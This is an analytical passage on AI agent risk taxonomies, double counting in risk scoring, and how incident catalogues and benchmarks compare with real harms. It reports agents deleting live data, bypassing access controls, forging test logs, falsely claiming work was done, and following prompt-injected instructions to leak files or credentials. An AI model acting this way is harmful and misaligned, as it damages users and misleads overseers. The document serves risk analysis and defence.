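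The study is weaker than its precise figures suggest. Its authors, from a small organisation that is applying for non-profit status, wrote it in response to a request for information from NIST. They used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, which one certified professional reviewed. The prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single systems, and a list selected for novelty is bound to make existing frameworks look incomplete. Even so, only five of the 193 threats were missing from all 16 frameworks. Most of the threats therefore already have a relevant category in at least one framework, but advice specific enough to follow is scarcer.

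It can also be unclear whether a category is missing. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) proposes several additions to OWASP's guidance for groups of agents. One is "context confusion", in which an agent reads messages from several others with different roles and fails to keep them apart. The paper marks this as not covered. But if the confusion led to an incident, Kumar and colleagues would probably file it under Cascading Failures, which they define as any fault that spreads across agents beyond its origin.

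### The workplace-agent study

Few studies have asked the people who might use a taxonomy whether it fits. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, did so after building a taxonomy for agents at work. They started from 2,078 computer-based tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The tasks span 209 jobs in 20 industries. For each task, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for up to five ways an agent could cause trouble. They told the model to consider the agent's abilities, its dealings with workers, and wider effects on the organisation and society. They also asked it whether the agent would replace or assist the worker in that task.

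This produced 8,356 scenarios. To check them, 45 workers from 10 of the jobs each rated ten scenarios from their own job. Their ratings averaged 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.94 for connection to the task. The researchers then added 222 workplace incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a live test in which people attacked agents.

They first tried to place each scenario in the taxonomy of generative AI risks by Li and colleagues. They then looked for themes among the scenarios that didn't fit, and added a subcategory or a whole category where a theme needed one. The result was 15 categories and 44 subcategories, in four groups covering how the agent executes tasks and the risks to workers, organisations and society.

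The incidents and the generated scenarios differed in the risks they covered. No generated scenario fell under "geopolitical and security risks", a category included only because of the incidents. But 21% of the generated scenarios concerned "capability erosion", in which workers gradually lose their skills or stop checking what the agent does. Incident databases tend to miss such slow harms. As La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge, the percentages cover only what the language model wrote, so they don't measure how often these harms happen.

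They also compared their 15 categories with ten older classifications, including the MIT repository. Nine of the ten fully covered discriminatory outcomes, but only two fully covered erroneous actions by an agent, and none fully covered operational or strategic failures. This gap looks serious, though the researchers both wrote the categories and judged the matches. Part of the gap also comes from a difference in purpose. A classification of harms to the public has no particular reason to include a company's downtime, which matters a great deal to the company's own reviewers.

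The user test had 26 participants, who worked in software engineering, data science, design, healthcare or finance. Each participant received five scenarios that had not been used to build the taxonomy, some generated and some from real incidents. They classified every scenario with three taxonomies, which appeared in random order under neutral names, and could answer "no good fit". This produced 130 classifications for each taxonomy.

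| | Workplace agents (La Malfa and colleagues) | Generative AI (Li and colleagues) | AI in general (MIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level categories | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Found a category | 97.7% | 96.2% | 96.9% |
| "No good fit" | 2.3% (3 of 130) | 3.8% (5 of 130) | 3.1% (4 of 130) |

The specialised taxonomy has almost no advantage if the test is only whether a category exists for each scenario. It left one fewer scenario without a category than the MIT taxonomy, which was not meant for agents and has half as many categories. With numbers this small, repeating the test could easily change the order.

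People found the specialised taxonomy a little easier to use than the one for generative AI, rating it 5.75 on average against 5.46 on a scale from 1 to 7. In 130 direct comparisons, they preferred the specialised taxonomy in 54 and the other in 30, with 46 ties. La Malfa and colleagues report a 64% preference for the specialised taxonomy, but this excludes ties; with ties included, the figure is 42%. The difference in ease is statistically significant, but the test treats the 130 ratings as independent when they came from only 26 people, so the result is less secure than it appears. Many of the scenarios also came from the same process that produced the specialised taxonomy, which probably helped it.

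These comparisons exclude the MIT taxonomy because 52% of the classifications made with it went into one category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". La Malfa and colleagues say that this made the taxonomy look easy to use although its categories did not match the risks well. That seems right, and it is the most useful finding of the study. A taxonomy with one enormous category will do well on ease of use and coverage, because people can put any risk they are unsure about in that category.

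The participants' comments show what the broad category left out. In one scenario, an agent prescribed the wrong medication. A family doctor said that the workplace taxonomy captured the consequences for the patient, while the generative AI taxonomy drew attention to data and privacy, and the MIT taxonomy to the technical failure. All three taxonomies had a category for the case, but depending on which one a hospital used, it would have started by protecting patients, reviewing its data handling or testing the model.

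In this study, "found a category" means only that a participant chose one. La Malfa and colleagues don't report whether different people chose the same category for the same scenario. The participants also sorted problems that someone else had already described, rather than examining an agent and working out what might go wrong.

### Having a category and foreseeing the failure

The critics are mostly wrong about whether current lists have categories for what goes wrong. Read broadly, the lists have a category for nearly every known agent failure within their scope. Gaps remain in taxonomies made for other purposes, such as DeepMind's and Ant Group's, and it makes sense to add categories to those. But a broad category can cover a failure after it happens without helping anyone foresee it, and adding more broad categories won't change that.

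An experiment on agents suggests how much the difference matters. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* describes an offline reconstruction of the Replit deletion, in which Wang and colleagues asked agents to repair a search function in a demonstration application. The project's tests recreated a table in a database that the live site also used, so an agent that ran the tests to check its repair deleted the records on executives. Current models did this in about half of the sessions. In 15 otherwise identical sessions where the tests used a temporary database, no records were lost.

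The researchers then tried different warnings across their collection of rebuilt incidents. One was a note after each tool result that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests drop the production database. With this note, harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a note of the same length did not mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. Repeating the rule that the agent was supposed to follow left most of the harm in place, as did stating the fact without its consequence.

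A catalogue heading such as "tool misuse" resembles the notes that failed, because it mentions neither the database nor what will happen to it. The comparison is loose, since the notes were read by a language model in the middle of a task, while a human reviewer may have a week to think. The people who wrote the successful warnings also had the large advantage of knowing the hazard from the incident reports. Before a launch, somebody has to find out that the tests use the live database, and a reviewer can tick every category on the list without doing so.

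## How one failure comes to be counted several times

Most events in the Agent Incident Registry fit more than one OWASP category. This overlap does not affect coverage, but it can inflate the number of risks a company appears to have, or their total score, because one failure can be counted two or three times.

### Sources, failures and harms in one list

One failure is usually counted several times because a list mixes risk sources, failures and harms. Suppose a list has the entries "shared database", "tool misuse" and "loss of customer records". Each entry is reasonable by itself, but the Replit deletion matches all three. The shared database was the source, the tool misuse was the failure and the loss of records was the harm, so a reviewer who works down the list will count the deletion three times.

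*AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on models that monitor agents, notes that existing taxonomies often list prompt injection and unauthorised access as the same kind of risk, although prompt injection is a source of trouble and unauthorised access can result from it. The paper therefore replaces the single list with three separate dimensions and describes each event on all of them. The last column applies this scheme to an email agent that follows a stranger's hidden instructions and forwards confidential attachments.

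| Dimension | Question | Number of labels | The email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Where does the risk come from? | 8 | Indirect prompt injection |
| Failure mode | How does it show in what the agent does? | 11 | Improper tool use |
| Real-world harm | What damage follows? | 10 | Privacy and confidentiality harm |

The event now has one description with three parts, which is a real improvement, but labels still overlap, although the researchers say their scheme eliminates this. The failure mode "unconfirmed or over-privileged action", for example, fits the email agent about as well as "improper tool use" does. The researchers also classify their own example, unauthorised access, inconsistently, calling it a harm in the introduction and a kind of agent behaviour in the next section. The eight sources leave out shared databases and excessive permissions, so someone classifying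 the Replit deletion would probably have to choose "inherent agent or LLM failures", which draws attention to the model and away from the platform.

The MIT domain taxonomy has a similar problem. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that some of the taxonomy's domains, such as "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", can also be causes. If a chatbot invents a drug dose because its model is weak, a reviewer could file the failure under that domain or under misinformation, depending on whether they are thinking of the cause or the result. The paper proposes one taxonomy for harms and another for risk sources. Yet its taxonomy of harms includes cyberattacks and deepfakes, which most people would probably call causes of harm, so harms and their sources are harder to separate than they seem.

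Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, criticize catalogues that list dataset bias, discriminatory outcomes and lack of team diversity side by side. An auditor would measure the discriminatory outcomes, test for the ways they arise, and make recommendations about the causes, but a flat list doesn't show which of these tasks each entry calls for. Their own taxonomy, developed at an audit firm, has one entry for worse outcomes among protected groups and lists four ways this can happen under it, including barriers for disabled people and poorer service for some groups. They also merge two risks if an auditor would always test them together.

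### How much overlap there is

The clearest figures come from the registry, where Kumar and colleagues made 964 assignments of OWASP categories to the 451 events within the list's scope, an average of 2.14 per event. Of these events, 350 have more than one category. Adding up the category totals would therefore give more than twice the actual number of events.

Under the registry's rules, the email agent's single act would count as both Agent Goal Hijack and Tool Misuse. Some events do involve two failures, so a second category isn't always a duplicate. Replit's agent, for example, deleted the data and then made a false statement about the rollback. The average number of categories per event also depends on the method, because the rules add categories to those the curator had already chosen. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the totals to rank risks.

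The 12 failure modes that Wang, Zhu and colleagues derived from 695 incidents also overlap. Five of them, all concerning what happens while the agent is working, account for 692 labels, so with the other seven included, there are more labels than incidents. The researchers had already removed some duplication. For example, they initially had a separate group for incidents in which users could not tell what an agent could access, but merged it into "boundary violation" after deciding that both described the same breakdown from different points of view.

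Overlapping categories also lead people to label the same thing differently. If two reviewers file one failure under different headings and the company combines their lists, the combined list will contain that failure twice. Rao and colleagues found such disagreements when they checked GPT-4o's labels against the ones MIT's researchers had assigned by hand. The two sets agreed 83% of the time. Most of the mismatches were risks GPT-4o put under malicious use (32), misinformation (26) or system failures (22).

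Rao and colleagues concluded that these cases were not necessarily errors. One entry describes the risk of somebody using an ideal system for a purpose its creators did not intend. MIT classified it under system failures and GPT-4o under malicious use. Another entry says that AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks, which covers three domains. Rao and colleagues had some reason to judge GPT-4o's labels generously, because their catalogue relied on them, but in these two examples either answer seems defensible.

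People also disagree with one another. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of failures in groups of agents, three annotators labelled 536 cases using four categories and could choose more than one per case. All three chose the same set of categories in only 280 cases (52%). Much of the difficulty came from the category for agents that repeat themselves or stop making progress.

Better definitions help with this. In a pilot for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), agreement on the type of failure was only about 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers blamed ambiguous boundaries and rewrote their instructions. Agreement then rose to between 0.72 and 0.81, but this was between a person and a language model, so it doesn't show how well two people would agree. With their final definitions, Wang, Zhu and colleagues reached 0.74 to 0.93 between two people,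 depending on the failure mode. However, even if two people agree that an event belongs under three headings, adding up the headings will still count it three times.

### A $20,000 risk that looks like $60,000

Suppose a company thinks its coding agent has a 2% chance each year of deleting live customer records, at a cost of $1 million. The expected loss, meaning the average cost per year over the long run, is

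0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000

The company's list has headings for shared databases, tool misuse and loss of customer data. A reviewer enters the deletion under all three, with the same figures each time, and a spreadsheet adds them up:

$20,000 + $20,000 + $20,000 = $60,000

Each line is correct by itself, so somebody checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

The company also has an email agent with a 3% chance each year of sending a confidential contract to a competitor, which would again cost $1 million. This expected loss of $30,000 a year appears on the list once. The company is considering separating its databases, which would cost $25,000 a year and reduce the chance of a deletion from 2% to 0.5%.

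| | Deletion entered three times | Deletion entered once |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from the deletion | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss from the misdirected contract | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Larger risk | Deletion | Misdirected contract |
| Yearly saving from separate databases | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| Saving minus the $25,000 cost | $20,000 gain | $10,000 loss |

If it relied on the triple entry, the company would address the smaller risk first and spend $25,000 a year to save $15,000. Buying the control might still be right if losing $1 million would put the company out of business. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, Srivastava (2026) recommends that companies examine severe scenarios separately, because an expected loss can be small even when a severe outcome is possible. If the company buys the control, it should do so because of the possible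 severe loss, rather than because the benefit was counted three times.

The triple entry can also make a control look weaker than it is. If the reviewer lowers the figure under "shared databases" and forgets the other two headings, the total falls only to $45,000, although the real remaining risk is $5,000.

Srivastava allows a company to add expected losses only if it counts no loss twice. If the company doesn't know how far its entries overlap, the true figure lies somewhere between the largest entry and the sum, here between $20,000 and $60,000. Srivastava calls the sum the safe bound. The sum is sensible for deciding whether the company can tolerate the risk, because an overestimate is cautious. It is much less useful for choosing between risks, because overestimating the loss from the deletion can push the misdirected contract down the list.

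### One record for each event

The company can avoid the problem by keeping one record for each event and attaching the headings to it as labels.

| Part of the record | Deletion of customer records |
|---|---|
| Risk sources | The tests and the live site share a database, and the agent's account can delete tables |
| Failure | The agent runs a destructive command |
| Harm | The company loses customer records |
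| Labels | Shared databases, tool misuse, loss of customer data |
| Yearly probability and loss | 2%, $1 million |
| Expected loss | $20,000 |

Someone who searches for any of the three labels will find the deletion, but its cost appears only once. The total for both agents is now $20,000 + $30,000 = $50,000, instead of $90,000. *RiskNet* (2026), a collection of AI incidents from the news, similarly gives each incident one risk level and one cause label, but allows several labels from the MIT domains.

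Putting the source, failure and harm in one record also makes it easier to see how their figures fit together. They describe stages of one path, so the probabilities should be multiplied. Srivastava, building on earlier work, writes the expected loss from a failure as

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × average loss when harm occurs

The company's 2% might come from a 10% chance that the agent runs a destructive command on live data and a 20% chance that the backup then fails:

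0.10 × 0.20 × $1,000,000 = $20,000

Separating the databases reduces the 10%, and testing the backups reduces the 20%. Suppose each measure cuts its figure to a quarter. Either one alone would save $15,000, but the two together can't save $30,000 on a risk of $20,000. With both in place, the expected loss is

0.025 × 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $1,250

so they save $18,750. Whichever the company adds second is worth only $3,750 a year. This assumes that the measures work independently, which the company would need to check. A single faulty script could, for instance, connect the tests to live data and also stop the backups. Nobody has tested whether Srivastava's method as a whole improves decisions, but this arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

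Some reviewers avoid the problem by not adding scores. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade a risk by its worst test result. They illustrate this with published results for an old model, GPT-4-0314, which disclosed email addresses in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials as the prompts included more examples of disclosure. These results scored 1, 4 and 5 for severity, so the grade is based on the 5. If an auditor entered the last test twice by mistake, the grade would stay the same. Because the worst result doesn't show whether a problem is isolated or widespread, they also add a flag based on how many tests gave poor results. A duplicate could still affect that flag.

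It can also be unclear what counts as one event. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the open problems of incident reporting, along with whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. If an agent deletes the same table on Monday and again on Thursday, a company estimating its costs should count two losses, because it pays twice. The answer is less clear for public statistics when one flaw in a model affects a hundred companies. Kumar and colleagues give each attack campaign a single record, however many victims it had. This stops news coverage from inflating the count, but a campaign with thousands of victims then counts the same as an event with one.

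### What a single label hides

A company could also prevent double counting by allowing only one label per event, but it would lose information. Kumar and colleagues mark one category in each record as the main one. Keeping only that category would have discarded 513 of their 964 assignments, more than half, and left 451. Some of the discarded assignments would have been near-duplicates, but others would have recorded a separate, fixable weakness.

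Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show the difference in *Clawed and Dangerous* with an invented case in which a coding agent reads hidden instructions and leaks a developer's credentials. Prompt injection is the obvious label and a correct one, and it suggests filtering what the agent reads or training the model to resist such instructions. They then go through the system's life from specification to operation and find three more things to fix.

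| Stage | What went wrong | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Nobody had limited the agent to the project's own files | Deny access to stored credentials |
| Deployment | Nobody had checked the agent's tools before installing them | Verify where each tool comes from and what it can do |
| Operation | The logs did not connect the steps of the leak, so it went unnoticed for days | Record which action led to which |

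The limit on file access seems the most valuable of these, because it would protect the credentials even if the hidden instructions got past every filter. A reviewer who classified the failure only as "prompt injection" might never consider it.

Chen and colleagues designed the case to demonstrate their own taxonomy, so it was likely to favour it. The deployment failure is also less convincing than the other two. There is no sign in the case that anyone had tampered with the tools, and a tool that passed every check could still have sent the credentials out. Checking tools is good practice, but the lack of checks may not have contributed to this leak. Before adding a cause to a record, a reviewer should ask whether removing it would have prevented the harm, reduced it, or brought it to light sooner. Otherwise the record can end up listing everything that was wrong with the system at the time.

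### Whether overlap matters in a list of questions

People who write general catalogues can reply that this is a problem of counting, and that they wrote their lists to jog a reviewer's memory. Gipiškis and colleagues take roughly this position, and intend their catalogue as a checklist to make reviewers less likely to overlook something. They say that its categories overlap and are only a search aid, and they consider completeness more important than good organisation.

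Overlapping headings are mostly acceptable while reviewers are still looking for problems, because two headings that describe the same failure can prompt different questions about it. "Tool misuse" might lead a reviewer to ask which commands the agent can run, and "privilege abuse" to ask whose account it runs them under. Either question could uncover the danger to the customer records, so removing one heading to tidy the list could do more harm than good. Keeping both adds some reading, and may make a report seem more thorough than it is if its thirty entries describe only twelve problems.

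But reviewers normally go on from asking questions to scoring the entries, and the company then spends money according to the scores. Overlap between entries can distort these decisions even if nobody adds anything up. Three entries about the deletion could take three places in a top-ten list of risks and push out others. Or a reviewer who notices the overlap might divide the 2% among the three entries, so that each falls below the level at which the company acts.

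It therefore makes sense to use an overlapping list to find problems, then merge the answers into one record per event before scoring them. Merging takes some judgement because two entries may overlap only partly. For example, "tool misuse" also covers an agent that runs up a large bill with a paid service, which needs its own record. A simple test is to imagine that the event happens once and ask whether the two entries describe separate losses to the company or the same loss.

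## Do lists and tests look where harm happens?

Even after a company merges the duplicate entries in its risk list, it will usually have more risks than it can examine closely. It will probably spend most of its time on the risks that experts write about most or that a standard test covers. This makes sense only if experts and test designers concentrate on the failures that cause harm.

### Developers, researchers and recorded incidents

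Rao and colleagues used the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy to compare the risks that developers and researchers emphasise with recorded incidents of harm. For developers, they counted all 37,401 mentions of risk in model cards on Hugging Face. For researchers, they used the 967 entries then in the MIT repository. For harm, they used the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025.

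| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

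The developers' two main concerns, bias and models that work badly, account for just over half of the incidents. But the developers rarely mentioned malicious use, which accounts for more than a fifth.

Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers also overlook malicious use, but the evidence for this is weaker. GPT-4o labelled the incidents, while MIT's researchers labelled the risks in the repository. GPT-4o counted 32 of those risks as malicious use that MIT's researchers had put in other categories. Adding these to the 161 that MIT counted would raise malicious use to as much as 20% of the repository, not far below its 22% share of incidents.

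The mismatch is clearer in the subdomains. System safety makes up similar shares of researchers' entries (23%) and incidents (24%), but within that domain, 202 incidents concerned systems that were not capable or robust enough, and only 3 concerned an AI pursuing its own goals. The researchers' entries were split about evenly, with 70 on the first subject and 73 on the second. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents, but only 5% of researchers' entries and 2% of developers' mentions.

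Rao and colleagues defend the researchers' attention to jobs, inequality and the environment as forward-looking, because such harms build up slowly and seldom make the news. This is reasonable, since a profession can lose its skills, for example, without any single event for a newspaper to report. But because the news seldom covers these harms, we can't tell from the incident data whether 18% is too much attention or too little.

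In a report that draws on the same incident database, CSET argues that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is. Many of the incidents involved simple systems built for one purpose. CSET warns that safeguards aimed only at the model could miss harm caused by how an organisation integrates AI or by failures of human oversight. The warning seems right, although the weak correlation may partly reflect how many simple systems are in use and how long they have been in use.

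### Why a share of mentions is not recall

None of these percentages measures recall, because they show how much of the writing dealt with a failure, not whether a review had identified it beforehand. Suppose a list of 100 entries has one clear entry on scams that use a cloned voice, and 15% of the next year's incidents are scams of this kind. That entry is only 1% of the list, but it covers all of those incidents. A second list of 100 entries with 15 on scams, all about email, would match the 15% share but cover none of the incidents.

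Shares also add up to 100%, so when developers write more about bias, the share for fraud falls even if they write as much about fraud as before. Copying also changes the shares. The 37,401 mentions include only 2,863 distinct risks, so each is counted about 13 times on average. Rao and colleagues kept the duplicates because the other two sources also contain repeats. But a developer who copies a risk section along with a model may never have thought about its contents, and a few widely copied cards can dominate the total.

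The sources also describe different things. Developers write a model card before most users have decided how to use the model, and the developer of a translation model has little reason to discuss romance scams. The table is therefore best for suggesting which risks to check again. For example, someone reviewing a voice generator from its model card should ask about fraud even if the card doesn't mention it.

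### Coding agents in issue trackers and research papers

A comparison limited to one type of system avoids some of these problems. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) compared users' complaints about coding agents with research on AI that writes code. They collected 16,586 issues (public bug reports and requests) from the GitHub pages of 13 models and tools, including Claude Code. They used a vote among three language models to filter for issues that concerned safety, and people then read the remaining 789 and confirmed 547 failures.

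For the research, they began with 68,816 papers published at 22 leading venues between 2020 and 2025. Keyword searches, the same voting and manual reading narrowed these to 148, and following citations added 37, for a total of 185. They then sorted the issues and the papers into 33 types of risk, and one issue could count under several types.

| Type of failure | Issues | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Violating an instruction or constraint | 221 | 2 |
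| Destructive operations, such as deleting files | 134 | 0 |
| Bypassing access controls | 100 | 0 |
| Forgetting earlier context | 89 | 1 |
| Claiming without evidence to have done something | 86 | 0 |
| Forging evidence, such as test logs | 53 | 0 |
| Leaking secrets | 44 | 13 |
| Insecure coding practices | 41 | 0 |
| Package hallucination (importing software that does not exist) | 1 | 6 |
| Copyright violation | 1 | 10 |

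Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical severity. In one case, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a large business database at $375 a month and duplicated other services without any warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill that should have been about $30. A test that stopped once the services were running would have recorded a success.

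Much of the contrast between the columns comes from what each set of evidence was likely to capture. Al Hasan and Biswas define safety as freedom from unintended harm during ordinary use, so attacks fall largely outside their study. Users of an issue tracker also report what they notice, such as a missing folder. Few will complain that an agent copied someone else's code, and the owner of that code probably doesn't read the tracker. When an agent invents a package name, the installation often just fails and the user tries again, but the error becomes much more dangerous if an attacker publishes malicious software under that name. A single issue therefore doesn't show that the six papers lacked value.

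The selection of papers matters at least as much. The last automatic filter kept only papers mainly about generating code, which excludes a lot of research on agents. It would probably have excluded ToolEmu, a 2024 test of agents that use tools, even though ToolEmu appeared at one of the conferences that Al Hasan and Biswas searched. In that test, even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026). The papers also go back to 2020, when coding tools mostly completed lines of text and could not delete a database.

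At least one of the zeros is hard to take literally. The table counts no papers on insecure coding practices, and the example given for this type is code open to SQL injection, a common attack on databases. Yet Al Hasan and Biswas cite several studies of such weaknesses in generated code when they review earlier work. They also caution that the two columns are not directly comparable.

Researchers write papers about new problems they can measure, while a risk catalogue should also include dull and familiar dangers. The study therefore doesn't show that reviewers lack a heading for these failures. OWASP's list for agents, for example, has covered destructive commands under Tool Misuse since December 2025.

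It is more useful to people who design tests. Over 65% of the issues arose while an agent was fixing a bug or setting up software, which suggests testing agents on routine bug fixes in a project where something important could be lost. We can't tell whether these tasks are riskier than others, because nobody knows how often people use agents for each.

### Harm in use and demonstrated attacks

Wang and colleagues, who reconstructed the Replit deletion described earlier, also catalogued incidents involving agents of all kinds. They gathered 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and verified 244, where possible against a detailed source such as a company's postmortem. They kept the 199 in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm or achieved an attacker's goal, and the two largest groups of these have almost opposite causes.

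| Kind of event | Events | No attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a real party | 72 | 62 | 2 |
| Demonstrated attack on a released product | 89 | 1 | 76 |

The other 38 events were 28 failures in AI companies' own evaluations and 10 attack campaigns described in threat reports.

Among the 72 real harms, the most common cause was acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, recipient or amount (23 cases). The second most common was taking drastic steps that nobody had limited or asked the agent to confirm (21 cases). In one case, a user had told an email assistant only to suggest deletions. When the conversation grew too long, the assistant condensed it, lost the instruction, and deleted more than 200 emails.

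Language models assigned these labels, so they call for some caution. Another model labelled the 72 events afresh, and for 66 of them it agreed with the original label on whether there was an attacker. Even if all six of the other events did involve an attacker, 56 of the 72 events (78%) would still have none.

Prompt injection has so far caused only 2 of the 72 cases in this catalogue. Someone who learned about agents only from security demonstrations would expect it to cause most of the damage, because researchers design those demonstrations to show attacks.

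### Testing the blamed cause

A news report may blame the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues therefore rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, in 108 versions that they call replications. Nearly every replication has a matched control, a copy that lacks only the blamed cause. For a prompt injection, the control has harmless text of the same length in the same place. This matters because an agent might do the damage anyway, for example because the task itself leads to it. Ordinary software then checks whether files, money or messages ended up where they should not. The harm rate is the share of finished sessions that end in harm, and

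effect of the blamed cause = harm rate with it − harm rate without it

Across the five models tested, the harm rate was 18% to 33% with the blamed cause and at most 1% without it. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the cause (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 without it (0.2%), an effect of 17.7 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of their 108 replications, but in 51 of these, none of the five models caused harm in the main runs. The team later reproduced the harm in 39 of those 51, either with older and weaker models or after changes such as giving the agent more turns. So many of the reports describe mistakes that current models seldom make, or that depend on details the reports left out.

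The harm rates with the blamed cause present were as follows, with the number of replications in brackets.

| Model | No attacker (48) | Any attacker (60) | Untrusted instructions, such as prompt injection (43) | Malicious or altered tools and packages (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 16% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 26% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 13% | 0% | 62% |
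| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 32% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 37% | 28% | 67% |

The paper correctly stresses that replications without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection for all five models, though the difference for DeepSeek is a single percentage point. When all kinds of attack are counted, replications without an attacker caused more harm for only two of the five. Malicious tools account for this change, because an agent that installs one at the user's request will usually follow the tool's instructions. Planning only for accidents because of the paper's main finding would therefore miss the most successful attacks in it.

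These rates come from sessions that already contained the hazard, so they don't measure the chance of harm in ordinary use. They also vary widely between incidents. Which incident the team rebuilt explained 75% of the variation, while which model they used explained only 2%. A model's overall safety score is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in one company's system.

The Replit replication is an exception to this pattern. Current models deleted the records in about half of the sessions overall, but GPT-5.6-luna never did in 60 repeated sessions. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their makers' coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code. In three sessions each, both models asked for permission because of the code freeze, and neither deleted anything. So even for the same hazard, a company would need to test the model and product it actually uses.

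### Why the registry gives a lower figure

Attackers play a much larger part in the Agent Incident Registry. Kumar and colleagues base their main results on 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent, and 81 of these involved harm to a real party. The following breakdown adds up the counts in their appendix.

| How the event became known | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
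| Attack or attempted attack in use | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no adversary | 38 | 34 |
| Weakness reported to the vendor | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 336 | 81 |

No adversary was involved in 34 of the 81 harms, or 42%. For Wang and colleagues, the figure was 62 of 72, or 86%.

Some of the difference comes from which cases each team included. Wang and colleagues exclude cases in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, such as a criminal using an agent to break into other people's systems. The registry has a category for misuse, so it can include these cases. Wang and colleagues also count the ten attack campaigns from threat reports separately from the 72 real harms. If all ten were added to those harms, the share without an attacker would fall to 62 of 82, or 76%. The registry's search covered security advisories and threat intelligence, where accidents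 seldom appear.

The dates each catalogue covers also matter. The registry covers 2022 to early September 2026, while the other catalogue covers January 2025 to October 2026. That second catalogue has 13 events without an attacker for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026. Events with an attacker increased much less, from 50 to 59, so a later window will contain more accidents. Some of the rise may reflect greater openness, because 27 of the 90 events without an attacker come from AI companies' own evaluations. Nobody has matched the two catalogues record by record, so we can't say how much each of these reasons contributes.

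Which figure is more useful depends on who is using it. A company that wants to know what its own agent might do can reasonably leave out criminals' agents, but a government can't. The two catalogues show the same pattern for demonstrations. In the registry, reported weaknesses and research demonstrations make up 242 of the 336 records but only 3 of the 81 harms.

### What the tests cover

Tests of agents, usually called benchmarks, tend to follow the demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a benchmark from 2024, to see how much of their registry it represents. InjecAgent pairs each of 62 attacks with each of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use, which gives 1,054 cases. In every case, the tool returns text that contains an attacker's instruction.

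The registry divides agent systems into 12 "surfaces", such as browser agents, coding agents and shared memory. The cases in InjecAgent fall under three of them.

| Surface | Cases |
|---|---|
| Enterprise assistant | 434 |
| Browser agent | 434 |
| Coding agent | 186 |
| The other nine | 0 |

None of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases resembles the 92 failures in the full registry that involved no adversary. InjecAgent was built to test prompt injection, so this gap is not a flaw, but a good score on it is not evidence that an agent is safe in general. An agent that ignores every hidden instruction could still run its tests against the live database.

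The problem extends beyond one benchmark. Li, Fung and colleagues reviewed 40 safety benchmarks for agents and found that they mostly test dangers imposed from outside and give less attention to failures that begin within the agent. They also ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10, no better than chance, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). A company that picks an agent by its rank on one benchmark might have picked a quite different agent using another.

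Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked at 210 benchmarks for AI in general. They found that 170 of them, or 81%, test only known risks with triggers fixed in advance. They also object that most scores ignore how often people make each kind of request. Their remedy is a simple weighting:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

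They illustrate it with an old model, Claude 3 Haiku, and a large collection of real conversations. The last column below applies the formula to their figures.

| Type of request | Refused in the test | Share of real requests | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.90% |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.15% |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
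| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.001% |

(The paper prints different results for the first two rows, but those results don't follow from its own formula.) On the test score alone, violence looks like the weakest point. After weighting, unrefused requests for sexual content are about six times as common as those for violence. The formula ignores severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could matter more than many sexual ones. But the formula would be easy to adapt to agents. A company could count how often its agent deletes records or writes to strangers, and test those actions first.

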